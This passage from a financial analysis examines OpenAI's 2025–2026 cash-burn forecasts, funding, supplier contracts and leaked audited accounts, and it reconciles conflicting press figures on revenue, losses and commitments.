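The $17 billion figure dates from September 2025, when The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its forecast of cash burn through 2029 by about $80 billion, to $115 billion. Reuters covered the change in *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025), and PYMNTS gave the yearly amounts in *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029*. The table uses The Information's figures as The Decoder later compiled them. A minus sign means OpenAI expected to burn cash.

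| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | –$7bn | –$9bn |
| 2026 | –$8bn | –$17bn |
| 2027 | –$20bn | –$35bn |
| 2028 | –$11bn | –$47bn |
| 2029 | +$12bn | –$8bn |
| Total, 2025–2029 | –$34bn | –$116bn |
| 2030 | +$41bn | +$38bn |

Within months, OpenAI more than tripled the amount of cash it expected to need before 2030 but barely changed its forecast for 2030. Under the new forecast, OpenAI would go from burning $47 billion in 2028 to producing $38 billion in 2030.

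By January the forecast was also out of date. Fortune (2025) had noted in November that it predated OpenAI's latest computing deals. According to Fortune's September report, OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 to 2030. HSBC later assumed $792 billion for almost the same period. Even if HSBC's figure included a lot of optional capacity, that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Within weeks, OpenAI raised its forecast for 2026 to $25 billion.

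### IFR's $20 billion shortfall

In its issue of 24 January, IFR reported that OpenAI would be $20 billion short of cash in 2026, and that the gap would grow to about $130 billion over the following two years. More than $80 billion of deferred commitments were due in 2026, including some from the $250 billion Microsoft contract. IFR quoted Friar's passage about the light balance sheet and argued that the strategy was starting to backfire because the postponed bills were coming due.

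The figures came from investment banks that asked IFR not to name them because they were pitching OpenAI for work. A bank that hopes to sell OpenAI's shares has a reason to emphasise the gap, because it earns more if the company has to raise more. But a bank preparing a pitch also studies the client's finances closely and might see information that OpenAI does not publish. IFR attributed the figures to bank projections but did not show the calculation. OpenAI told IFR only that the estimates "aren't accurate". It gave no figures of its own, so it may have objected to the size of the commitments, their timing or the amount of cash the banks assumed.

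The estimates are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's forecast. OpenAI expected about $30 billion of revenue in 2026 and $17 billion of cash burn, which implies total spending of about $47 billion. If it had to pay the full $80 billion in cash, it would burn at least $50 billion before paying its staff.

A shortfall also differs from cash burn, because it is the amount a company still has to pay after using up its cash. HSBC had estimated in November that OpenAI had $17.5 billion of available cash. A $20 billion shortfall therefore implies a burn of about $37.5 billion, or more if OpenAI had more cash by January. This is over twice the September forecast, but well below the burn that paying $80 billion would require. The banks may have expected suppliers to accept some payments later, or counted other funding that IFR did not describe.

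OpenAI had raised $41 billion in 2025, and Altman was seeking another $50 billion in the Middle East, according to a Bloomberg report that IFR cited. Either sum would cover the $20 billion shortfall projected for 2026, but not the $130 billion that the banks projected next. Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst who had criticised OpenAI's contracts in October, told IFR that most of the 2025 money had come from SoftBank, which suggested that few other investors would put in so much. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, guessed that OpenAI might "squeak through" in 2026 and "hit the wall" in 2027.

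### Senator Warren's letter

Elizabeth Warren, who had questioned the White House in November, wrote to Altman on 28 January and asked him to promise that OpenAI would not seek a federal bailout if its revenue failed to cover its spending (Warren, 2026). She saw the light balance sheet as part of the danger, because OpenAI showed little debt of its own while partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave had become less stable by borrowing on its behalf.

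Warren estimated that OpenAI could fall up to $300 billion short of its $1.4 trillion of commitments. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, for a total of $1.1 trillion. She left out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, which would reduce the gap to about $210 billion. But she also left out salaries and every other cost outside the commitments, which would widen the gap.

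More importantly, Warren's calculation treated the whole $1.4 trillion as binding, although OpenAI had firmly committed to only about $625–640 billion. On her revenue assumptions, with 2026 and 2027 included, OpenAI could pay for its firm contracts and have about $550 billion left for other costs. If it earned half as much, its total revenue of about $595 billion would not cover even the firm contracts.

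## February to May 2026: plans cut and contracts renegotiated

Between February and May 2026, OpenAI lowered its spending target, dropped an expansion in Texas, gave up plans to own data centres, and changed its agreements with Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. These months were the first test of Friar's claim that OpenAI's contracts were flexible. The company got out of several plans at little or no cost, but there is no public sign that it reduced a signed order for computing power.

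### The $600 billion target

In February, OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). It had previously spoken of $1.4 trillion in commitments. But it raised its revenue forecast for 2030 from about $200 billion to more than $280 billion.

The two spending totals cover different periods. The $1.4 trillion ran to 2033, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* noted, so it averaged $175 billion a year. The new target averages about $120 billion a year over five years. OpenAI expected its spending to rise over time, so its plans for the years before 2030 may have shrunk by much less than those averages suggest.

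OpenAI also expected to need more outside money than before. The same month, Muppidi and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, in The Information, reported internal forecasts that raised cumulative cash burn through 2030 by about $111 billion. Burn from 2026 to 2029 would total $218 billion, twice the September forecast, according to yearly figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Training and running models would cost $665 billion through 2030, more than the $600 billion target, perhaps because the two figures count different costs or years.

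The table gives a rough estimate of how much of the target OpenAI had already promised to pay, assuming even payments over each contract and a term of five to ten years for the Microsoft contract. It includes the Amazon contract that OpenAI enlarged a week later and a $10 billion order placed with the chipmaker Cerebras in January, but leaves out older contracts with Microsoft.

| Supplier | Total | Due by the end of 2030 |
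|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300bn | $240bn |
| Microsoft | $250bn | $130bn–$250bn |
| Amazon | $138bn | $88bn |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22bn | $22bn |
| AMD, first gigawatt only | $15bn–$30bn | $15bn–$30bn |
| Cerebras | $10bn | $10bn |
| Total | $735bn–$750bn | $505bn–$640bn |

The $600 billion target is near the top of that range, so OpenAI seems to have cut its plans to roughly the amount it had already signed for. Most of what it cut was probably capacity it had announced but not ordered. The chip companies lost possible future sales, but OpenAI owed them nothing for the change.

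### Nvidia's letter of intent

Under the September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion for each gigawatt OpenAI installed, up to $100 billion. In February, Huang told reporters that Nvidia would "invest one step at a time", Fortune (2026) reported. On 4 March he said that investing the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026).

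Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's new funding round. The investment did not depend on how many chips OpenAI installed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*.

OpenAI lost the prospect of another $70 billion, which it will have to find elsewhere if it ever builds all 10 GW. But the new terms were better for the first $30 billion. Under the letter, OpenAI would have had to install 3 GW, at a total cost of about $150 billion, to receive that much. It also gave up fewer shares, since $30 billion bought about 3.5% of OpenAI at the round's $852 billion valuation, compared with 6% at the previous autumn's $500 billion valuation.

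### A larger contract with Amazon

On 27 February, a week after news of the lower spending target, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services by $100 billion over eight years. It committed to use about 2 GW of capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, according to an Amazon press release. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI as part of the partnership.

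If the $100 billion is spread evenly over eight years and 2 GW, the new capacity costs $6.25 billion per gigawatt a year, less than half of what the Oracle contract seems to cost. The real price is probably higher, because Amazon will not have all 2 GW ready on the first day.

This is some evidence for Friar's claim of flexibility across providers and hardware, because OpenAI was free to choose a cheaper chip from another supplier. However, the Amazon contract did not replace any of OpenAI's older ones. OpenAI's fixed payments rose by $100 billion, and it will have to pay for any capacity it has ordered but cannot use.

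Amazon's investment came with more conditions than OpenAI's purchases seem to have. GeekWire, a technology news site, examined the filings and found that Amazon owed $15 billion by the end of March. Amazon had to pay the other $35 billion only if OpenAI moved to list its shares or reached an undisclosed milestone, though Amazon could choose to pay earlier. The obligation would expire at the end of 2028, or sooner if the companies ended their collaboration agreement.

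Amazon had paid all $35 billion by about the end of July, although OpenAI had not gone public. In its filing, Amazon did not identify the milestones that released the money, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026).

### The $122 billion funding round

OpenAI closed the round on 31 March with $122 billion of "committed capital" at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (OpenAI (2026)). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported the amounts from the three largest investors.

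| Investor | Amount | Business with OpenAI | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50bn | Cloud contracts worth $138bn | $15bn at first, $35bn conditional |
| Nvidia | $30bn | Chips, mostly through cloud companies | Three instalments planned |
| SoftBank | $30bn | Data centres, through SB Energy | Three instalments planned |
| Others, including Microsoft | $12bn | Microsoft sells cloud services | Not published |

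Amazon and Nvidia therefore provided $80 billion, or about two-thirds of the total. Including SoftBank, companies that also do business with OpenAI provided at least 90%. The condition on Amazon's second payment applied to 29% of the round. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) reported the instalment plan while the companies were still negotiating. If the instalments were equal and the first ones were due at closing, OpenAI would have received at most $47 billion then.

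Amazon and Nvidia would probably get back the equivalent of their combined $80 billion investment within a few years. OpenAI's two contracts with Amazon average about $18 billion a year, so its payments would exceed Amazon's $50 billion investment in less than three years. Nvidia invested $30 billion, which is about what it earns from the equipment in one gigawatt of computing capacity, and OpenAI planned to start installing a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin generation in the second half of 2026.

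This is circular financing on a larger scale than anything the companies had completed in 2025, but it does not mean that the suppliers were paying for all their own sales. Amazon's investment equals 36% of what OpenAI promised to pay it, and the remaining $88 billion has to come from customers or other investors.

OpenAI also had other support from suppliers. The Information reported in May that OpenAI stood to gain over $5 billion from rights to buy Cerebras shares very cheaply when that company listed.

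The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) pointed out that the new money almost exactly matched the $111 billion increase in forecast cash burn, even before the last investors joined. OpenAI reportedly had about $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025. Together with the $122 billion, that would cover its forecast burn until almost the end of 2028, or until about mid-2028 without Amazon's conditional payment.

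The $40 billion also casts doubt on the $20 billion shortfall that IFR's banks had projected for 2026, because it could have covered the $25 billion OpenAI expected to burn that year without any new fundraising. The round kept OpenAI's balance sheet light by adding shareholders' money instead of debt, and the company still had not drawn on its bank credit line, which it enlarged to about $4.7 billion.

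### The dropped expansion at Abilene

Oracle and OpenAI had a firm plan for eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, with a capacity of about 1.2 GW. In September 2025 they also announced a possible 600 MW expansion nearby. They dropped it in early March 2026 after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026).

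The companies had never completed a lease for the extra space (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*). Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its statements defended the original campus and the wider 4.5 GW agreement, and Bloomberg had not said that either was ending. OpenAI's infrastructure chief, Sachin Katti, confirmed that the company had considered a further expansion but chosen other locations. A source told Reuters that another campus already under construction would provide the 600 MW (Babu and Singh, 2026, *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*).

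Timing may have mattered as much as money. The expansion would not have power for about a year. By then Nvidia would be selling its Rubin chips, but the site was designed for the older Blackwell generation. OpenAI had not signed for the expansion; if it had, a right to switch hardware would have been useful.

Crusoe, the developer, lost its expected tenant and needed another. Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and encouraged Meta to take it, to keep AMD's chips out. By the end of the month, Microsoft had agreed to a 900 MW project at Abilene with two buildings and its own power plant, according to w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026).

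The quick replacement suggests that good sites were still scarce in spring 2026, which supports Oracle's argument that it could find other customers. But Crusoe's task was fairly easy, because the site was in its early stages and the new tenant could still choose its own chips. If OpenAI left the original campus, Oracle would have to find a customer for buildings already full of Blackwell chips.

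### Lenders and the retreat from owned sites

OpenAI had spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres. Its staff looked for sites that could support between 800 MW and 1.2 GW each, and executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build the sites and lease them back to OpenAI. The Information reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that OpenAI found it would have to pay much more than a stronger borrower. Lenders offered better terms if a company like Oracle signed the lease.

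The difference could be expensive. An extra two percentage points of interest on a $50 billion data centre would cost $1 billion a year.

The Deep Dive reported that by March 2026 OpenAI had dropped its plans to own sites and was renting from cloud companies and developers instead. OpenAI reorganised its Stargate staff under Katti into separate groups for design, partnerships and operations. Katti called lenders' caution understandable, saying, "They don't want to go into a boom-and-bust cycle."

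In this case OpenAI partnered at least partly because it could afford nothing else, though Friar had presented partnering as a way to manage risk. OpenAI returned to a site of its own that summer.

The retreat moved the debt to suppliers, which will try to recover its cost through their prices. OpenAI also kept some of the construction risk. It and Oracle reportedly agreed to share cost overruns and savings on their 4.5 GW of sites, although the split is not public. If that is right, OpenAI would owe part of any overrun even though it does not own the sites.

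### Microsoft's share of revenue

On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that it did not change their own agreement (Microsoft, 2026). Azure remained the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's ordinary API, which handles each request separately. Amazon would offer a new product that keeps track of earlier steps in a task, and the companies treated this product as outside Microsoft's exclusive rights.

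OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement on 27 April. Under the new terms, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it earns from OpenAI's technology.

The largest change was to OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. OpenAI had been paying 20% of its revenue, which could have come to $135 billion through 2030 if it met its targets, according to The Information. MT Newswires' *OpenAI Poised for $97 Billion in Savings Through 2030* (2026) reported that the new agreement keeps that percentage until 2030 but caps the total at $38 billion. The $97 billion difference is the potential saving, before subtracting the payments OpenAI will no longer receive from Microsoft.

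How much OpenAI saves depends on its revenue. At 20% of revenue, payments of $135 billion imply total revenue of $675 billion, which fits a rise from $30 billion in 2026 to about $280 billion in 2030. The table assumes the cap covers the same years.

| OpenAI's revenue, 2026–2030 | Old payment | New payment | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $675bn, as planned | $135bn | $38bn | $97bn |
| $338bn, half the plan | $68bn | $38bn | $30bn |
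| $190bn | $38bn | $38bn | None |

The cap therefore helps OpenAI most if the company succeeds. In a bad year it would help little or not at all, because a revenue share already falls when revenue falls. OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services is a much greater risk in a downturn, and there is no sign that the new terms reduced it.

Microsoft bore the cost of the cap, but it owned around a quarter of OpenAI, so it would recover some of the money through the value of its shares. According to The Information, it had already received about twice its $13 billion investment. OpenAI was able to renegotiate a signed contract with a supplier that was also a large shareholder. Oracle has no comparable stake and much more debt, so it would find a similar concession harder to afford.

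### Friar's reported doubts

On 5 April, The Information reported that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI would not be ready to list its shares in 2026. Altman wanted to list that autumn, according to Fahrutdinov, a reporter at Oninvest. Friar's reasons included the amount of preparation still to do and the risk from OpenAI's spending commitments. According to a passage Zitron quotes in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, she was not sure that OpenAI needed to spend so much on servers, or that its slowing revenue growth would support the commitments.

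The Information also reported that Friar had stopped reporting directly to Altman in August 2025 and that he had left her out of some important meetings (Peers, *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera*). OpenAI replied that the two were "fully aligned that durable access to compute is at the core" of its strategy (Friedman, *OpenAI's Q4 2026 IPO Might not Happen*). The reply does not address when OpenAI should go public or whether its revenue would grow fast enough.

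On 27 April The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets in 2026 and its goal of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. Friar had warned colleagues that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if growth did not pick up, and directors had begun to question its data-centre deals, according to Quartz (2026). Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous" in a joint statement to Reuters, Fortune (2026) reported.

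After the report, SoftBank's shares fell nearly 10%, CoreWeave's 7% and Oracle's about 5%, according to *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026). Munster, whose firm owned part of OpenAI, thought investors were overreacting. He noted that the Journal had not made clear whether OpenAI missed its normal forecasts or more ambitious "stretch" targets, or by how much.

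The account of Friar's views on the listing comes from a person who spoke to her, so it may be incomplete. But sources cited by two newspapers described similar concerns about computing costs, and those concerns are hard to reconcile with very flexible contracts. OpenAI's finance chief would have less reason to worry about paying for capacity if the company could cancel it whenever growth slowed. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but said it had not decided on the timing and that "it may be a while".

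### Do the commitments shrink when revenue does?

On 28 April, the research firm PitchBook sided with the doubters in *OpenAI: The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026). Its analyst Harrison Rolfes wrote that OpenAI had $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations that "do not flex downward", even though its revenue could fall. He expected OpenAI to go public in mid- to late 2027 at the earliest, because investors would want to see several good quarters first.

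Rolfes also took the joint denial as a sign that the Journal's report was close to accurate. This argument is weak because executives would also deny a false report.

His total includes much spending that could still shrink. The amounts in his chart add up to $1.25 trillion, apparently because he updated the Amazon figure but not the headline. For Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, he reused Tunguz's estimates from the previous November, most of which OpenAI had not firmly agreed to pay. Huang had also ruled out the $100 billion Nvidia investment eight weeks earlier. Excluding the amounts not known to be binding leaves about $725–740 billion.

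For that remainder, events in these months mostly support Rolfes. OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion before signing a lease, and Nvidia replaced its letter of intent without owing compensation. By contrast, Oracle's 4.5 GW agreement stayed in place, and the Amazon contract grew. The Microsoft amendment reduced a signed obligation, but that obligation already varied with revenue.

Rolfes illustrated the danger with OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which averages $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue he expected OpenAI to have that year. The comparison probably overstates the first year's bill, because OpenAI pays for capacity as Oracle delivers it and the sites will open gradually. Later payments would then have to exceed $60 billion a year for the contract to reach its full value in five years.

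There is also no evidence that OpenAI asked Oracle or CoreWeave to accept less. It had little reason to ask while computing power was scarce. In 2025 it had bought expensive capacity at short notice because demand exceeded its forecasts, which helped push its adjusted gross margin down to 33%, below its 46% target. A supplier might agree to a smaller order while other customers are waiting for the same machines. It would be much less willing during a general fall in demand, when Oracle would still owe rent on leases of 15 years or more.

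## June 2026: what OpenAI's accounts showed

OpenAI had never published audited accounts, so until June 2026 outsiders estimated its losses and commitments from leaked forecasts, Microsoft's filings and announced contract values. That month, reporters obtained two sets of its figures. Ed Zitron, a blogger and critic of the AI industry, published the main figures from the audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), and the Financial Times checked them independently. A week later, The Information described OpenAI's financial statements to 31 March 2026 under a headline that used Friar's phrase "light balance sheet", *OpenAI's Light Balance Sheet Could Face a Hard Look Before IPO*.

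The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones, because an auditor had examined them and two publications had seen them. Quarterly figures are normally unaudited, and Reuters could not immediately verify The Information's first report on the quarter (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*). OpenAI declined to comment on the annual accounts (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*). Zitron published only selected lines, without the notes in which a company explains its contracts.

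### Revenue and costs in 2025

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70bn | $13.07bn |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the models for customers) | $2.65bn | $7.50bn |
| Research and development | $7.81bn | $19.18bn |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11bn | $5.73bn |
| General and administrative | $0.91bn | $1.57bn |
| Total costs | $12.48bn | $34.0bn |
| Operating loss | $8.78bn | $20.92bn |

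OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its costs in 2025. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue that year, down from $3.37 in 2024. *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) gave the 2025 spending as $1.60, but that is the operating loss per dollar of revenue.

Customers paid $5.6 billion more than the direct cost of serving them, so the operating loss came from other spending, above all research. Edwards suggested that OpenAI could move towards profit by cutting research and marketing. Even with no marketing, OpenAI would have had to cut research spending by about 79% to break even in 2025, and it would probably have lost customers to competitors with better models.

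The accounts imply a gross margin of 43%, well above the adjusted 33% reported earlier for 2025. The two measures must count different costs, but the published figures do not show which, so the trend is unclear. Gross margin rose from 33% to 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, but 39% would be a decline from the audited 43%.

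### Why $13 billion and $20 billion are both right

Friar had said in January that annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* put the gap between that figure and the audited $13.07 billion down to "funny business math", but the two figures agree. Annualized revenue of $20 billion means about $1.67 billion in the last month of the year. Friar's figure for the end of 2024, $6 billion, means $0.5 billion a month. If monthly revenue rose steadily from one to the other, the total for the year would be:

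12 × ($0.5bn + $1.67bn) ÷ 2 ≈ $13bn

The audited accounts therefore support the revenue figures in Friar's post. They also match OpenAI's mid-2025 forecast of $13 billion. Revenue was well above an earlier internal target of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion, or an average of $1.9 billion a month. That continues 2025's pace of growth if December's revenue was about $1.67 billion. But TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) put monthly revenue at nearly $2 billion by the end of 2025. If so, revenue hardly grew during the quarter. To reach about $30 billion in 2026, OpenAI would need to average $8.1 billion a quarter over the remaining three quarters.

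### Four figures for one year's loss

Press reports in June gave OpenAI's 2025 loss as about $60 billion, $39 billion, $21 billion or $8 billion. The first three figures come from different lines of the same accounts.

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $20.92bn |
| Revaluation of investors' rights and warrants | +$41.55bn |
| Interest and other items, net | –$2.12bn |
| Net loss of the whole group | $60.35bn |
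| Assigned to noncontrolling members | –$17.87bn |
| Assigned to redeemable noncontrolling interests | –$3.95bn |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $38.53bn |

The revaluation cost OpenAI no cash. The Financial Times, as summarised by Gizmodo, explained that investors held rights that could convert into shares, and that US rules required OpenAI to record those rights as liabilities. When the company's value rises, the liability grows, and the company records the increase as a loss. For example, if an investor pays $1 billion for such a right when the company is worth $300 billion, and the company's value then rises to $500 billion, the right is worth about $1.67 billion and the company records a loss of about $0.67 billion.

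This kind of charge may also explain Microsoft's results from autumn 2025, which implied that OpenAI had lost about $12.6 billion in three months. That is more than twice its average quarterly operating loss for the year.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI recorded another $12.4 billion of losses from revaluing investors' rights in the first quarter of 2026, months after it converted to a for-profit company. Several outlets called the earlier revaluation a one-time cost of that conversion, but these losses could continue for as long as OpenAI carries such rights as liabilities. A share listing would normally end them by turning the rights into ordinary shares.

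The next adjustment divides the loss among owners. A company that controls a business but owns only part of it reports all of that business's loss, then assigns some of it to the other owners. The whole group still has to pay the costs, although Zitron wrote that OpenAI had removed them this way and that it was unclear what the entries meant. "Members" are legally the owners of a limited liability company, so the $17.87 billion is probably the share of outside investors and staff who held stakes in OpenAI's business before the restructuring. "Redeemable" interests are stakes that the company may have to buy back.

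In his headline, Zitron compares the final line with the $5.09 billion for 2024, an increase of nearly eight times. The operating loss, which grew 2.4 times, is a better measure of how the business changed because the revaluation and the division among owners do not affect it.

The Financial Times attributed the $8 billion figure to a person familiar with OpenAI's finances. TechSpot wrote that removing the revaluation brings the loss close to $8 billion, but subtracting the $41.55 billion revaluation from the $60.35 billion loss leaves $18.8 billion. The $8 billion figure is an estimate of cash burn, because it also excludes share-based staff pay and computing that OpenAI covered with Microsoft credits, according to people familiar with the accounts.

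The $8 billion figure is plausible as cash burn. Fortune had reported a mid-2025 forecast of about $22 billion in spending and a $9 billion loss. Revenue of $13 billion plus $8 billion of burn gives $21 billion of cash spending, slightly less than the forecast. The other $13 billion of recorded costs would then be shares, credits and bills that OpenAI had not yet paid. Pay in shares is still a cost to existing shareholders because it reduces their stake. The operating loss is the better measure of whether the business covers its costs, while cash burn shows how long the money will last.

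### The first quarter of 2026

OpenAI's revenue and cash burn had both tripled from a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. Compared with an average quarter of 2025, the loss grew at about the same rate as revenue.

| | Average quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.3bn | $5.7bn |
| Operating loss | $5.2bn | $9.3bn |
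| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.60 | $1.63 |
| Cash burn | About $2bn | $3.7bn |

The improvement that Edwards noted between 2024 and 2025 had therefore stopped, at least for one quarter.

Pay in shares accounted for $2.3 billion of the gap between the operating loss and cash burn. Without it, the operating loss would have been $7 billion, which matches the adjusted loss in *An Eye on OpenAI*, a note by the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). Rolfes describes the $7 billion as cash that OpenAI "burned", but the company burned only $3.7 billion.

 

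OpenAI also paid $488 million of its computing bills in shares, according to *OpenAI's confidential IPO documents revealed* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting by the cryptocurrency site ChainCatcher. That leaves about $2.8 billion of the gap, which could include unpaid bills, customers' advance payments and interest on OpenAI's cash.

OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, up from $40 billion in December. It burned $3.7 billion in the meantime, so it must have received about $37 billion from outside. No more than about 30% of the $122 billion funding round had therefore arrived by the day the round closed.

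Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, compared roughly $25 billion of cash in the audited accounts with the $20.92 billion operating loss and concluded that OpenAI had about a year's money left. That estimate is too low because it leaves out some $15 billion of securities, which OpenAI could presumably sell, and treats the whole operating loss as cash spending. At the $25 billion of cash burn that OpenAI forecast for 2026, the $40 billion of cash and securities it held in December would have lasted about 19 months.

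### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI records rented computing for training mainly under research and development, and computing that answers customers' requests under cost of revenue. Zitron's figures show how much of each category went to one supplier, Microsoft.

| 2025 | Total cost | Expenses to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.50bn | $6.05bn | 81% |
| Research and development | $19.18bn | $10.59bn | 55% |
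| Sales and marketing | $5.73bn | $0.53bn | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57bn | $0.04bn | 3% |
| Total | $34.0bn | $17.2bn | 51% |

Some of the $17.2 billion may not be for computing. OpenAI also owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue, or about $2.6 billion, and the published line items do not show where it recorded that payment. If the $17.2 billion includes it, the remaining $14.6 billion is still more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

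OpenAI used about 1.25 GW on average in 2025, so the $14.6 billion, which excludes CoreWeave and other suppliers, works out to nearly $12 billion per gigawatt. The Oracle contract costs about $13 billion per gigawatt a year, so OpenAI's older capacity was probably not much cheaper than the capacity it has agreed to buy.

OpenAI recorded the full price of its 2025 computing in that year's accounts, so renting does not make the 2025 loss look smaller. The loss excludes the computing OpenAI has promised to buy in later years.

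The $17.2 billion is also an expense rather than a cash payment, although Zitron and others wrote that OpenAI "paid" it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about two and a half months of that expense at the year's average rate.

OpenAI also received money from two of its large shareholders in 2025, $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors put the total at about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. This circular business was a modest part of revenue, and most of the rest came from customers without a large stake in OpenAI. The Microsoft figure also suggests that OpenAI gave up little in April 2026, when Microsoft stopped giving it a share of revenue from OpenAI's technology.

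OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft seems to have fallen slightly in early 2026. About 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in the first quarter went to related parties (companies with close ties to it, such as large shareholders), according to The Next Web. Microsoft alone had received 81% in 2025. The drop fits Friar's claim that OpenAI could spread its work across providers.

### The balance sheet on 31 March 2026

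| | Amount | Where a company reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities | Over $73bn | Balance sheet |
| Debt | None | Balance sheet |
| Lease liabilities | Under $750m | Balance sheet |
| Capital expenditure in the quarter | $46m | Cash flow statement |
| Purchase commitments | About $665bn | Notes |

By these figures, OpenAI's balance sheet was light in the sense Friar meant. At OpenAI's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt of data centre, $46 million would build less than a thousandth of a gigawatt. Oracle spent about 300 times as much money in an average quarter of its last financial year.

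OpenAI owed money to Microsoft and other suppliers, and it had recorded investors' rights as liabilities. ChainCatcher was wrong to equate having no debt with having no liabilities in its headline.

OpenAI's lease liability of less than $750 million means that it accounted for almost all the computing it was using as a service rather than a lease. It was using about 1.9 GW by the end of 2025, and treating even one gigawatt on five-year terms as a lease would have created a liability of around $52 billion. Sites that had not yet opened, including the one in Milam County, could still be recorded as leases.

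The $665 billion figure for commitments needs more caution, because the same number has been used for two other things. In February, The Information reported it as OpenAI's forecast cost of training and running models through 2030. In June, Rolfes used it for cumulative cash burn over that period, which is almost certainly a mistake, since OpenAI's forecast burn for 2026 to 2029 was $218 billion. The commitments and the February forecast could match by coincidence, or someone may have confused them.

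The $665 billion total is plausible, however. OpenAI's known contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, AMD and Cerebras totalled $735–750 billion. Computing already used, and CoreWeave amounts that were only maximums, could explain part of the difference. If the total is right, most of those contracts are firm and OpenAI had committed to less than half of Altman's $1.4 trillion, which would give some support to Friar's claim that it buys in stages.

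OpenAI's commitments are still very large for a company of its size, at 51 times its 2025 revenue and nine times its cash and securities. In *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, a post on a financial software company's blog, Leung (2026) counted $829 billion of purchase and construction commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle combined. OpenAI's commitments equal 80% of that total, but the five companies' combined revenue is more than 100 times OpenAI's.

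### Payment dates and cancellation rights

The reported total of $665 billion does not include a payment schedule. Spread evenly, it would be $133 billion a year over five years or $66.5 billion a year over ten. OpenAI expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, so it could afford either if it met its plan, but the five-year schedule would require far more outside money before then.

Rolfes estimated that committed computing would cost $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. The 2026 figure looks too low, since OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft alone were $17.2 billion in 2025. On his schedule, OpenAI would still have about $535 billion to pay after 2028. OpenAI also kept changing its spending plans, and by July it forecast $856 billion for computing, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

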